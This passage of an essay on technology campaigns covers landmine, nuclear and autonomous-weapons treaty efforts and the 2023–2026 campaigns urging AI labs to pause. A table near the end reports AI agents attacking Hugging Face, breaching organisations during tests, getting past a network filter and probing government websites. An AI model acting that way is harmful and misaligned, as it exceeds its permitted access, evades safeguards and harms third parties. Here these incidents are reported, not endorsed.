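Harrison's remaining reason was that consumer pressure on AI labs was weak. British shoppers could switch to a rival supermarket's GM-free soup at no cost, and GM food offered them little. But AI labs in 2023 were deliberately losing money, gave many models away and sold to so many kinds of users that a boycott looked hopeless. He thought public pressure might still win smaller changes, and pointed to Google, which let a military drone contract lapse in 2018 after about 3,000 employees objected. His point about losses is weaker now that the labs have large revenues to protect, but a boycott would still be difficult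 because millions of people find the products useful.

Another difference may matter more than any of these. A GM crop needed approval before anyone could sell it in Europe, so disagreement among governments kept it off the market until the Commission was willing to override them, which took almost five years. An AI company needs no licence to train a model in the United States or Europe, so it can carry on while governments disagree, and each extra decision that a proposed restriction must pass through is another chance for it to fail. To get the advantage that GM campaigners had, AI campaigners would first need a law requiring developers to get approval before training a frontier model, and they would have to get that law passed without the advantage.

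## Technology campaigns that went to international bodies

Some treaty talks let any participating government block a restriction, so a campaign faces more possible vetoes there than in any parliament. In November 2026 the members of a UN weapons convention met in Geneva to consider binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a human decision. About 100 countries wanted such rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The convention did not adopt them because it decides by consensus and Russia, the United States and Israel were opposed.

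Campaigners against landmines and nuclear weapons had met the same obstacle years earlier and got round it by helping friendly governments set up talks elsewhere. Each campaign won a treaty that bans its weapon outright, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

### How campaigners work a meeting of states

A campaign group can't vote at a UN conference and in practice needs a government to put forward its proposal. The best sponsors are governments with capable diplomats and no stake in the weapon in question. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway have done this repeatedly, and some of the same diplomats have moved from one campaign to the next.

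The friendly government then has to get the issue onto an agenda. In the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, it can propose a resolution. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, usually votes on it in October or November, and the full Assembly votes again in December. These resolutions do not bind governments, but the Assembly can use them to request a report from the Secretary-General or convene a conference to write a treaty. At a meeting of an existing treaty's members, campaigners want a mandate, the sentence that sets the purpose of the next round of talks. Diplomats argue at length over its verb, because a mandate to "negotiate" commits governments to trying for an agreement, whereas talks to "discuss" an issue can continue indefinitely without one.

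Campaigners also supply governments with text. A small foreign ministry may have one official covering a dozen arms agreements, who will often welcome a draft definition or a list of likely objections. Some governments put campaigners on their delegations.

An international body's decision rule matters at least as much as a campaign's arguments. Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no government formally objects. Governments with large arsenals insist on consensus, and they have a fair point, since a treaty would not bind them unless they joined it.

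### From Geneva to Ottawa

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or can't be aimed only at soldiers. Its original rules on landmines did not cover civil wars, where armies and rebels were laying many of the mines. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with Jody Williams as coordinator. French groups pressed their government, and in 1993 France asked for a conference to review the convention.

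The review opened in Vienna in September 1995 and lasted until May 1996. Although decisions required consensus, the delegates banned laser weapons designed to blind people, which no army yet relied on. The United States, Russia and China all later accepted that ban. Mines were harder to restrict because armies already had millions of them. The conference required new anti-personnel mines to be detectable and most mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days, but governments could put off these requirements for nine years.

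During these sessions campaigners began meeting privately with the few governments that already wanted a ban on mines. In October 1996 Canada hosted about 50 of the more sympathetic governments in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated, which surprised even his allies. Austria wrote the first draft. The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body in Geneva, which never began talks on mines.

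Two rules of the Ottawa process protected the draft treaty. Governments had to endorse the aim of a ban before they could take full part in the final talks, in Oslo in September 1997, and the conference could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and it withdrew its proposals. Under a consensus rule, it could have insisted on the exceptions or blocked the treaty. In December, 122 states signed, and Williams and the campaign received that year's Nobel Peace Prize. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas did not join.

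### The nuclear ban

An international doctors' group started the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Melbourne in 2007. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament in good faith but sets no date. When ICAN began, the Conference on Disarmament had not produced a treaty since 1996.

ICAN and its allies first shifted the talks to the harm nuclear weapons do to people. Norway hosted a conference in Oslo in 2013 on the effects of a nuclear explosion on people and whether relief workers could cope, and Mexico and Austria each held another in 2014. Because the conferences were about human harm, states without nuclear weapons had as much right to speak as states that had them. Attendance rose from about 127 governments in Oslo to 158 in Vienna.

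The campaign's allies then turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2015 the Assembly set up a working group that could decide by vote, and the following summer the group recommended negotiations. In December 2016 the Assembly called a conference by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The United States had urged its NATO allies in writing to vote no, and nearly all of them did. The Netherlands abstained and was the only NATO member to attend the conference. After the peace group PAX collected some 45,000 signatures, the Dutch parliament had told the government to take part.

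On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, so the petition had brought it to the conference without changing its policy. The United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join. By October 2025, 95 states had signed the treaty and 74 had become parties (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed or joined it.

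### Whether a ban affects states that stay out

Supporters of these treaties think that a ban stigmatizes a weapon, even among governments that never signed. They argue that manufacturers lose customers and investors, allies become reluctant to help, and generals decide that the weapon is not worth the trouble. Critics answer that most of the states that sign were not going to use the weapon anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a general version of this argument in 1996, warning that high compliance with a treaty may only mean that it required little.

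The supporters' best evidence comes from landmines. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still do. Egypt and Israel are among those that stopped, though neither joined the treaty. The United States has used hardly any since the 1991 Gulf War. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013. Adam Bower's book *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) argues from such changes that a treaty can influence the powers that reject it.

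Some of this happened too early for the treaty to have caused it. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa signing, although campaigners had also helped bring that about. The treaty has also done worse as governments have come to fear invasion. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States supplied some to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave.

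The evidence that the nuclear ban has had an effect is much weaker. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, decided in 2018 to sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. ICAN credits the treaty, though ABP referred more broadly to changes in society. Germany and Norway, which rely on American nuclear protection, sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's members but not to the third, in 2025. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of China's arsenal rose from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. The treaty took effect only in 2021, so it may need more time. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty is not doing well either. Its members again failed to reach consensus in May 2026, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026).

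The two records are compatible if the effect of a ban depends on how much the countries outside it value the weapon. Most armies could manage without anti-personnel mines fairly easily, at least in peacetime, but nuclear-armed governments believe their survival depends on their weapons. Governments that see frontier AI as decisive in a contest with a rival would probably behave more like the nuclear-armed states.

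### Killer robots at the UN

Stop Killer Robots has worked at the UN longer than any other AI campaign. Human Rights Watch and other groups, several of which had worked on the landmine campaign, formed the coalition in October 2012 and launched it publicly in London in April 2013. The coalition wants a treaty that keeps humans in control of the use of force.

The campaign against autonomous weapons got onto the UN's agenda quickly. In 2013 a UN human rights expert called for national moratoriums, and that November France, which was chairing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), won agreement for a first round of informal talks in 2014. A formal group of government experts replaced these talks in 2017. The CCW suited the subject because it had already banned blinding lasers before anyone used them. But the experts could only hold discussions, and in 2019 they agreed on eleven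 nonbinding guiding principles. At the 2021 review conference many governments asked for a mandate to negotiate, but the conference approved only further discussion. In March 2022 Russia blocked the agenda, so the experts met informally.

Austria then went to the General Assembly, as the campaign against nuclear weapons had done. It led the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the First Committee approved on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report. *UN to Address Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Klare, 2023) quotes the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, one of the main architects of the nuclear ban, as saying that the report was meant to prepare the ground for regulation. The next year's resolution brought talks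 to New York, where every UN member could take part, including the many that have not joined the CCW.

| Vote in the full General Assembly | For | Against | Abstaining | Countries against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

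The vote totals have barely changed since 2024, but the opposition has become more powerful. The United States did not vote against the resolutions in 2023 or 2024, but it did in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. China abstained in 2023 and again in 2025. In October 2026 the First Committee went further than earlier resolutions and called for negotiations, and 163 states voted for that text. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

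Counting votes this way gives Tuvalu the same weight as the United States, and a government that builds no such weapons gives up nothing by voting yes. Campaigners can still learn from the votes which states might join a treaty, and undecided governments can see that they would be in a large majority.

### Work in national capitals

The delegates in Geneva follow instructions from home, so the coalition's member organisations also lobby their own governments. Alongside *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the Stop Killer Robots website asks supporters to press their representatives to back a global ban. Like PauseAI's letter-writing, this appeals to national politicians for a global remedy, roughly the reverse of the boomerang pattern.

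The results have been uneven. Belgium's parliament passed a resolution against killer robots in July 2018, and Belgium was one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in Geneva in 2026, though after eight years the resolution may be only part of the reason. Also in 2018, Germany's governing parties promised in their coalition agreement to work for a worldwide ban. But Germany, together with France, was promoting a non-binding political declaration at the CCW, which many campaigners thought too weak. The coalition's promise may have been sincere, but it left diplomats free to pursue a ban through milder measures.

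The campaign has had least success with the governments that could stop it. The United States voted for the resolutions under Joe Biden, but even then it preferred a voluntary declaration on military AI to a treaty. Campaigners can do little in Moscow. They are strongest in countries that would probably have supported a treaty without much persuasion, a weakness that Downs and his colleagues would predict.

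### The 2026 deadline

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding instrument by 2026. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), describes this as a deadline for launching negotiations. But his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that he wanted an instrument "negotiated and even concluded before the end of this year", as quoted in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Her account matches his original call, though he missed the deadline under either account.

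Treaty talks still looked possible in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Defining these weapons had been a main source of delay, because a broad definition might include air-defence guns that armies have used for decades, while a narrow one might not cover any weapons.

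The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, in particular to the European Union's right to speak, and the organisers had to cancel some formal meetings. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the conference ended without adopting its agenda. A state that wants no result can therefore use up the week with procedural objections, without having to reject a final text.

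The conference ended at about four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after a night of argument over a few words. Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, rather than to "negotiate" one. According to Rauf, Russia got the words "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. The group of experts will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which could be a binding protocol or a set of guidelines.

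Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). She has a point, because earlier mandates had not committed the members to producing any instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the nuclear ban, said that governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

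Under the two-thirds voting rule used at the 1997 Oslo conference, 86 of the CCW's 128 members could have opened treaty negotiations. Roughly 100 countries wanted binding rules, which would have been enough if all of them were members and had voted that way. The conference would then have had to negotiate without the consent of the United States, Russia and Israel.

### Staying or leaving

Rauf thinks the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked, though he expects them to first see what the next two years produce. Their model would be the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives. When the CCW refused to negotiate on these in 2006, Norway invited willing states to do so, and 107 of them agreed on a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in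 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine.

Leaving also puts pressure on the states that stay. In November 2007, with the Oslo Process under way, the CCW's members agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions. The resulting draft would have banned only munitions made before 1980. Campaigners and about 50 governments opposed it as a step backwards, and this time the consensus rule helped supporters of a strict ban defeat the draft in 2011.

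A third route is to negotiate by consensus and vote if consensus fails. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at the end of a UN conference, and five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. That worked because the United States already accepted the text and the objectors were few and isolated. The objectors to a treaty on autonomous weapons, by contrast, include the United States, the largest military power.

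The earlier formula for comparing targets can also be applied to the choice between staying in a consensus forum and leaving it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong treaty has a 3 percent chance in the consensus forum, where it would cover 95 percent of the activity, and a 30 percent chance in a forum of willing states, which account for only 5 percent of it. If both treaties are equally likely to last, the comparison can leave out durability.

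| Forum | Chance of a strong treaty | Share of activity affected | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus forum | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.029 |
| Willing states, outsiders change nothing | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Willing states, outsiders cut their activity by a fifth | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.072 |

Leaving the forum is better than staying only if the resulting treaty makes countries that don't join cut back by more than about 5 percent. The choice of forum therefore depends largely on whether bans influence those countries. Campaigners who want to leave are counting on them to respond as they did to the landmine ban rather than the nuclear ban.

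Autonomous weapons probably lie between mines and nuclear warheads. Armed drones are cheap, and many countries can build them. According to Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, drones of all kinds cause most casualties in Ukraine, so armies have a strong reason to remove the human operator, which makes drones harder to jam. Poland, which gave up on the landmine treaty in 2025, abstained on autonomous weapons the same year, and other states that feel threatened may hesitate too. The most important powers can also deal with each other directly. Trump and Xi did so in Shenzhen that same week, when they discussed keeping humans involved in major military operations. But that route leaves out the 163 states that voted for negotiations.

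## Campaigns aimed at AI companies

Most of the 163 states that voted for talks on autonomous weapons have no frontier AI developer on their territory, so their votes do little to slow frontier AI development. The first big campaign on frontier AI instead wrote to the developers and treated government action as a fallback.

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. Its signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and it had 27,565 signatures by early May.

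The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains why the letter addressed companies. Only a few companies could train the models covered by the pause. The institute believed that their leaders would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. It also thought six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It cited as a precedent the biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments and then agreed on safety rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Most of those biologists worked at universities, though, and gave up little money by waiting.

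No lab agreed to pause. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have kept to the letter's terms for a while without accepting them. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. If the organiser didn't expect the addressees to comply, the letter must have been partly for other readers. Within days, the institute reported that UNESCO was using it to press its member states on AI ethics. When the six months ran out, the institute itself turned to governments in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

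### Hunger strikes at two offices

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had helped start StopAI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives through AI development and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. In 2022 Reichstadter had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade to declare a climate emergency.

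Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter. He told Business Insider (*The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes*, 2025) that he wanted Demis Hassabis to say DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other labs did too. A company could keep that promise and still train stronger models for its own use. By March 2026 Trazzi's group was asking companies to stop developing frontier models, not just releasing them.

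Trazzi fainted and ended his hunger strike after about a week, on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter lasted 30 days. The strikes got a good deal of press coverage, but neither company responded (Morgan, 2026). Trazzi later said in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, the announcement of his documentary, that DeepMind employees had supported him internally, but nobody outside the campaign seems to have confirmed this.

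### What Hassabis and Amodei said

In January 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang interviewed Hassabis at Davos and asked whether he would advocate for a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reprints part of a newsletter by Robert Wright. He added that he had long dreamed of the labs collaborating scientifically as they approached human-level AI.

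Stop The AI Race, Trazzi's new group, took Hassabis's answer as proof that "public pressure works". The hunger strikes may well have led people to ask the question. But Hassabis said he had already stated this view publicly, and Chang had asked whether he would advocate a pause, which is a weaker commitment than promising that DeepMind would stop.

It is less clear what Amodei said at Davos. In the group's first invitation to its March protest, he says that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. In a later version from Stop The AI Race, he says that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. The second is a much weaker commitment, because other companies are also in the race.

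Anthropic then removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its position now depends on its rivals, whereas the old pledge depended only on its own models. The change is bad news for anyone relying on company promises, but it is also fairly good evidence that Anthropic wants to keep going as long as others do, which is the preference a conditional pause assumes.

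### Three marches

In late February 2026 PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* estimated 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. The marchers agreed on slowing down but on little else. Many talked about data centres and water, some illustrators were angry that AI companies had used their work, and PauseAI's speakers talked about extinction. Although the march went past company offices, Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force, which only a government could set up, to decide how AI develops.

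Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI in San Francisco on 21 March. Its only demand was that Amodei, Altman and Musk each commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" of protesters. Trazzi claimed nearly 200 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. His figure may come from the group's event page, which lists 189 people as having gone but counts registrations.

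The group planned its second march for 27 June and held it on 11 July, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It no longer named Musk. The San Francisco Chronicle counted more than 200 people, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. The writer Robin Sloan, who marched, put the crowd in the "low hundreds", and Financial Express said about 400. None of them explained how they counted, so turnout is best given as a range of 200 to 400.

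Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would have stayed away from a march with the theme "AI BAD", but came because the group had an actual objective that companies could conceivably meet. Other marchers carried signs about slop and regulation, and the Chronicle described the group's aim as an international agreement that would include China. It is reasonable to think the promise sought from companies is meant to lead there, but no chief executive can deliver such an agreement.

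Financial Express reported that the companies had not responded directly to the demand, but Anthropic had come close to meeting it five weeks earlier. On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems for checking compliance existed and other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Trazzi objected that expecting to do something is different from committing to it.

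In July Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*). If the body found major risks, the leading labs could coordinate a slowdown. At the end of the month, Altman told reporters there was a "need to pace" development. By then, three of the four executives the group had named since September had expressed sympathy publicly, but none had made the promise.

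### The conditional pause as a game

The 2023 letter asked every lab to pause at the same time, and any lab that paused first would have been at a disadvantage until the others followed. Under the conditional pause, campaigners ask each lab for a statement, and no lab has to pause until all of them have made one.

Suppose two firms can each stop or continue. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each firm, with the first firm's payoff first.

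| | Second firm stops | Second firm continues |
|---|---|---|
| First firm stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First firm continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first firm does better by stopping if the second stops (4 against 3), because it would rather be safe than ahead, and by continuing if the second continues (2 against 0). Both stopping and both continuing are therefore stable, although everyone prefers that both stop. If the payoff for continuing while the other firm stops were 5 instead of 3, continuing would be better whatever the other firm did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

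How confident does a firm have to be before it stops? If p is the chance that its rival will stop, then stopping is worth 4p and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so the firm should stop when

4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3

More rivals make this much harder. There are about ten developers at or near the frontier, including the Chinese ones, so each has nine rivals. If one holdout does as much damage as nine, a firm needs a two-thirds chance that all nine will stop. When the rivals decide independently, it has to be about 96 percent sure that each one will stop. At 90 percent each, the chance that all nine stop is 39 percent. In practice the labs watch and copy each other, which would help.

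A conditional promise removes most of this guesswork. No firm stops until every firm has promised and the auditors are in place, so a firm that signs early never gets the payoff of 0. It keeps getting 2 until those conditions are met, and 4 afterwards. Signing also has drawbacks that aren't in the table. The firm admits that its main product may be too dangerous to improve, which is awkward to explain to investors, and regulators can quote the admission.

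Signing such a promise is also weak evidence of a chief executive's intentions, because one who is sure that some rival will never sign can sign without intending to stop.

The group's invitation to the second march (Stop The AI Race, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2018 charter as a similar commitment. The charter says that if a safety-minded project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. This would end the race without pausing the technology, because OpenAI would be helping the other project finish.

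### How the promise can fail

The condition covers every other major lab in the world, so if one refuses, the others are released from it. Mark Zuckerberg seems likely to refuse. He told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web. None of the marches went near a Chinese lab.

The effect of the promise also depends on which companies count as "major". If the word covers only the American leaders, they could all sign and stop, and a Chinese developer of free models would then catch up and continue. Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months in late 2025, so a pause without the open developers would leave the pausing firms with a rival at their level, and an excuse to restart, after roughly three months. The 2023 claim that six months was too short for others to catch up was reasonable when the gap was about a year, but it would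 be risky to repeat now. If "major" covers everyone within three months of the frontier, the promise may never take effect.

The campaign wants independent auditors to check that companies keep to a pause, and Anthropic's own statement treats the lack of a checking system as the reason it cannot commit yet. Auditors could look for very large training runs, because the number of chips involved is hard to hide, and the 2023 letter suggested a limit on the computing power used in training. But research into making training more efficient needs far fewer chips, so a company could technically keep its promise and still come out of the pause with much better methods.

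In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development". Verifying a worldwide pause would require evaluators like these, but at more than two companies.

Competition law makes it risky for an AI company even to say that it will pause if its rivals do. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on a call the terms on which his company would end a price war with its only rival. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A conditional offer to pause has the same form, but a pause for safety is much easier to justify than a price rise, and the commission might not want to bring such a case.

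*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme intended to get around the problem of unanimity. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would also pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. This scheme could take effect several times a year, whereas the campaign's promise would take effect at most once. Developers would still have to believe their rivals' test results.

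*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for employees rather than their bosses. Each would promise to stop working on more capable models for K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed it. No single employee can block the pledge, but it would fail if nobody at one of the labs dared to sign, and Chinese labs are the obvious worry.

### Whether companies are better targets than in 2023

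Harrison argued in 2023 that AI labs made poor targets because they were deliberately losing money and did not depend on near-term profit. The labs' revenue is now far higher, though the reported figures may be off by quite a lot. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion ("OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B"). Reuters cited a single source for an annual rate above $65 billion at Anthropic by the end of July ("Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says").

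Protesters may not be able to threaten much of this revenue. If all 400 people in the highest estimate of the July march's turnout cancelled $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriptions, OpenAI would lose $96,000 a year. Cutting $70 billion in revenue by 1 percent would take about 2.9 million cancellations.

Planned share offerings probably matter more than subscriptions. In September OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Reuters, "OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports"), roughly 20 times the revenue figure. At that ratio, the company loses about $20 in value for each dollar of yearly revenue that investors stop expecting. Companies preparing to sell shares also have to describe their risks to buyers, and a scandal in those months is unusually damaging. This gives campaigners some power to win outside audits or a delayed release.

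The same valuation makes a halt harder to win. A company valued for its expected growth would lose most of that value by promising to stop growing. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, the harm that activists can threaten has risen since 2023, but so has the cost of giving in, and probably by more. Harrison's argument still holds for Google, whose parent company earns most of its money from advertising and could pay for DeepMind's research for years without any AI profit.

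Share offerings also make a company's safety talk look self-interested. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* reported that critics of Anthropic's June proposal called it cover for the company's planned offering. The investor David Sacks mocked labs that warn about the end of humanity and then "race ahead anyway".

Employees look like a stronger source of pressure, since they are scarce and could easily move to a rival, but the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had management's support. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer among the signatories, and Anthropic endorsed the letter and said that its chief executive had signed. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. When management signs, a letter becomes a joint request to Washington rather than pressure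 on management. Google's employees were better placed to win a concession in 2018 because they objected to one contract that management wanted to keep.

### The training pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some of their work in 2026, without waiting for anyone else.

| Company and date | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | One kind of training for its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
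| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | An agent had got past a network filter in a training run |

The first entry is based on OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) and the second on Anthropic's "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026). For the third, the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press disagree about which security failure was the trigger. The Press Trust of India cites the network filter, while the Associated Press cites summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

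No source credits the protests for any of these pauses. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios attributed the mood for a slowdown to the labs' disclosures about their own models. The campaigners claim credit for Hassabis's answer at Davos, which was a remark rather than a pause.

Several hundred people marched from OpenAI's office on 11 July, and within weeks OpenAI had paused some of its training. The timing does not show that the march led to the pause, because OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face the same day, and the attack alone would explain the pause.

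A comparison between companies also suggests that protest did not cause the pauses, though the cases are few. Protests at Google DeepMind included the London hunger strike, the February march and a stop on the July route, but no comparable pause there had become public by early October. The pauses came at the two companies whose models had broken into other people's systems. Protest may still have mattered in ways that leave no public record, though an internal document or memoir might one day show it. Years of campaigning had made "pause" an ordinary word, and executives in a crisis tend to choose options that people have already discussed.

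Each company's main excuse has been that it can't stop while others continue, but OpenAI halted part of its training in August while its rivals carried on, and it still began releasing a new flagship model on 3 September. Steven Sinofsky's remark that "They could just stop" was right for a pause of a few weeks. The pauses don't show that a lab could stop for a year, however, because they were partial halts to repair security, after which both companies meant to resume.

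### Whether a company's promise is worth having

Many campaigners think that companies should not be making these decisions at all. The 2023 letter said that the decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", though it also asked those leaders to pause. Anthropic's February rewrite is the best evidence for the doubters. The company had built much of its reputation on caution, but it gave up its voluntary pledge when keeping it looked expensive, and no court or regulator could object. If the most safety-minded lab does this, a signature from Musk would offer little reassurance.

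Trazzi told Business Insider in 2025 that public statements from enough of the labs' leaders would produce worldwide coordination on a pause, and he told Campbell in March 2026 that he thought a pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed. A company's promise to pause if its rivals do is meant to make things easier for governments. A senator who hears that limits would ruin American companies could answer that the companies had already accepted them, provided their rivals did too. In Putnam's terms, the promise would enlarge the set of treaties that could win approval at home. It would help even if the person making it was insincere, since going back on it in public would be embarrassing.

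Politicians may still treat a promise as a substitute for a law. They are less likely to do so with a conditional promise than with an ordinary voluntary code, because a conditional promise has no effect on its own and its terms openly call for others to act.

The events of 2026 support Trazzi's reasoning only a little so far. By mid-September, both Amodei and Altman were calling for government help in pacing frontier AI development, which is weaker than the promise but would serve the same purpose with legislators. The federal government had not responded, and Trazzi's group decided to try San Francisco's city government. Its route for 17 September went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall.

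## Campaigns aimed at national and local governments

AI risk campaigners who want government action have mostly gone to national legislators, so San Francisco's City Hall was an odd place for one campaign to finish a march. PauseAI and ControlAI have both approached national legislators for long enough to have a record, but they differ on why legislators do so little. PauseAI thinks that many of them agree with campaigners but have no political reason to act, while ControlAI thinks that most have never heard the argument.

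### Persuaded, with no reason to act

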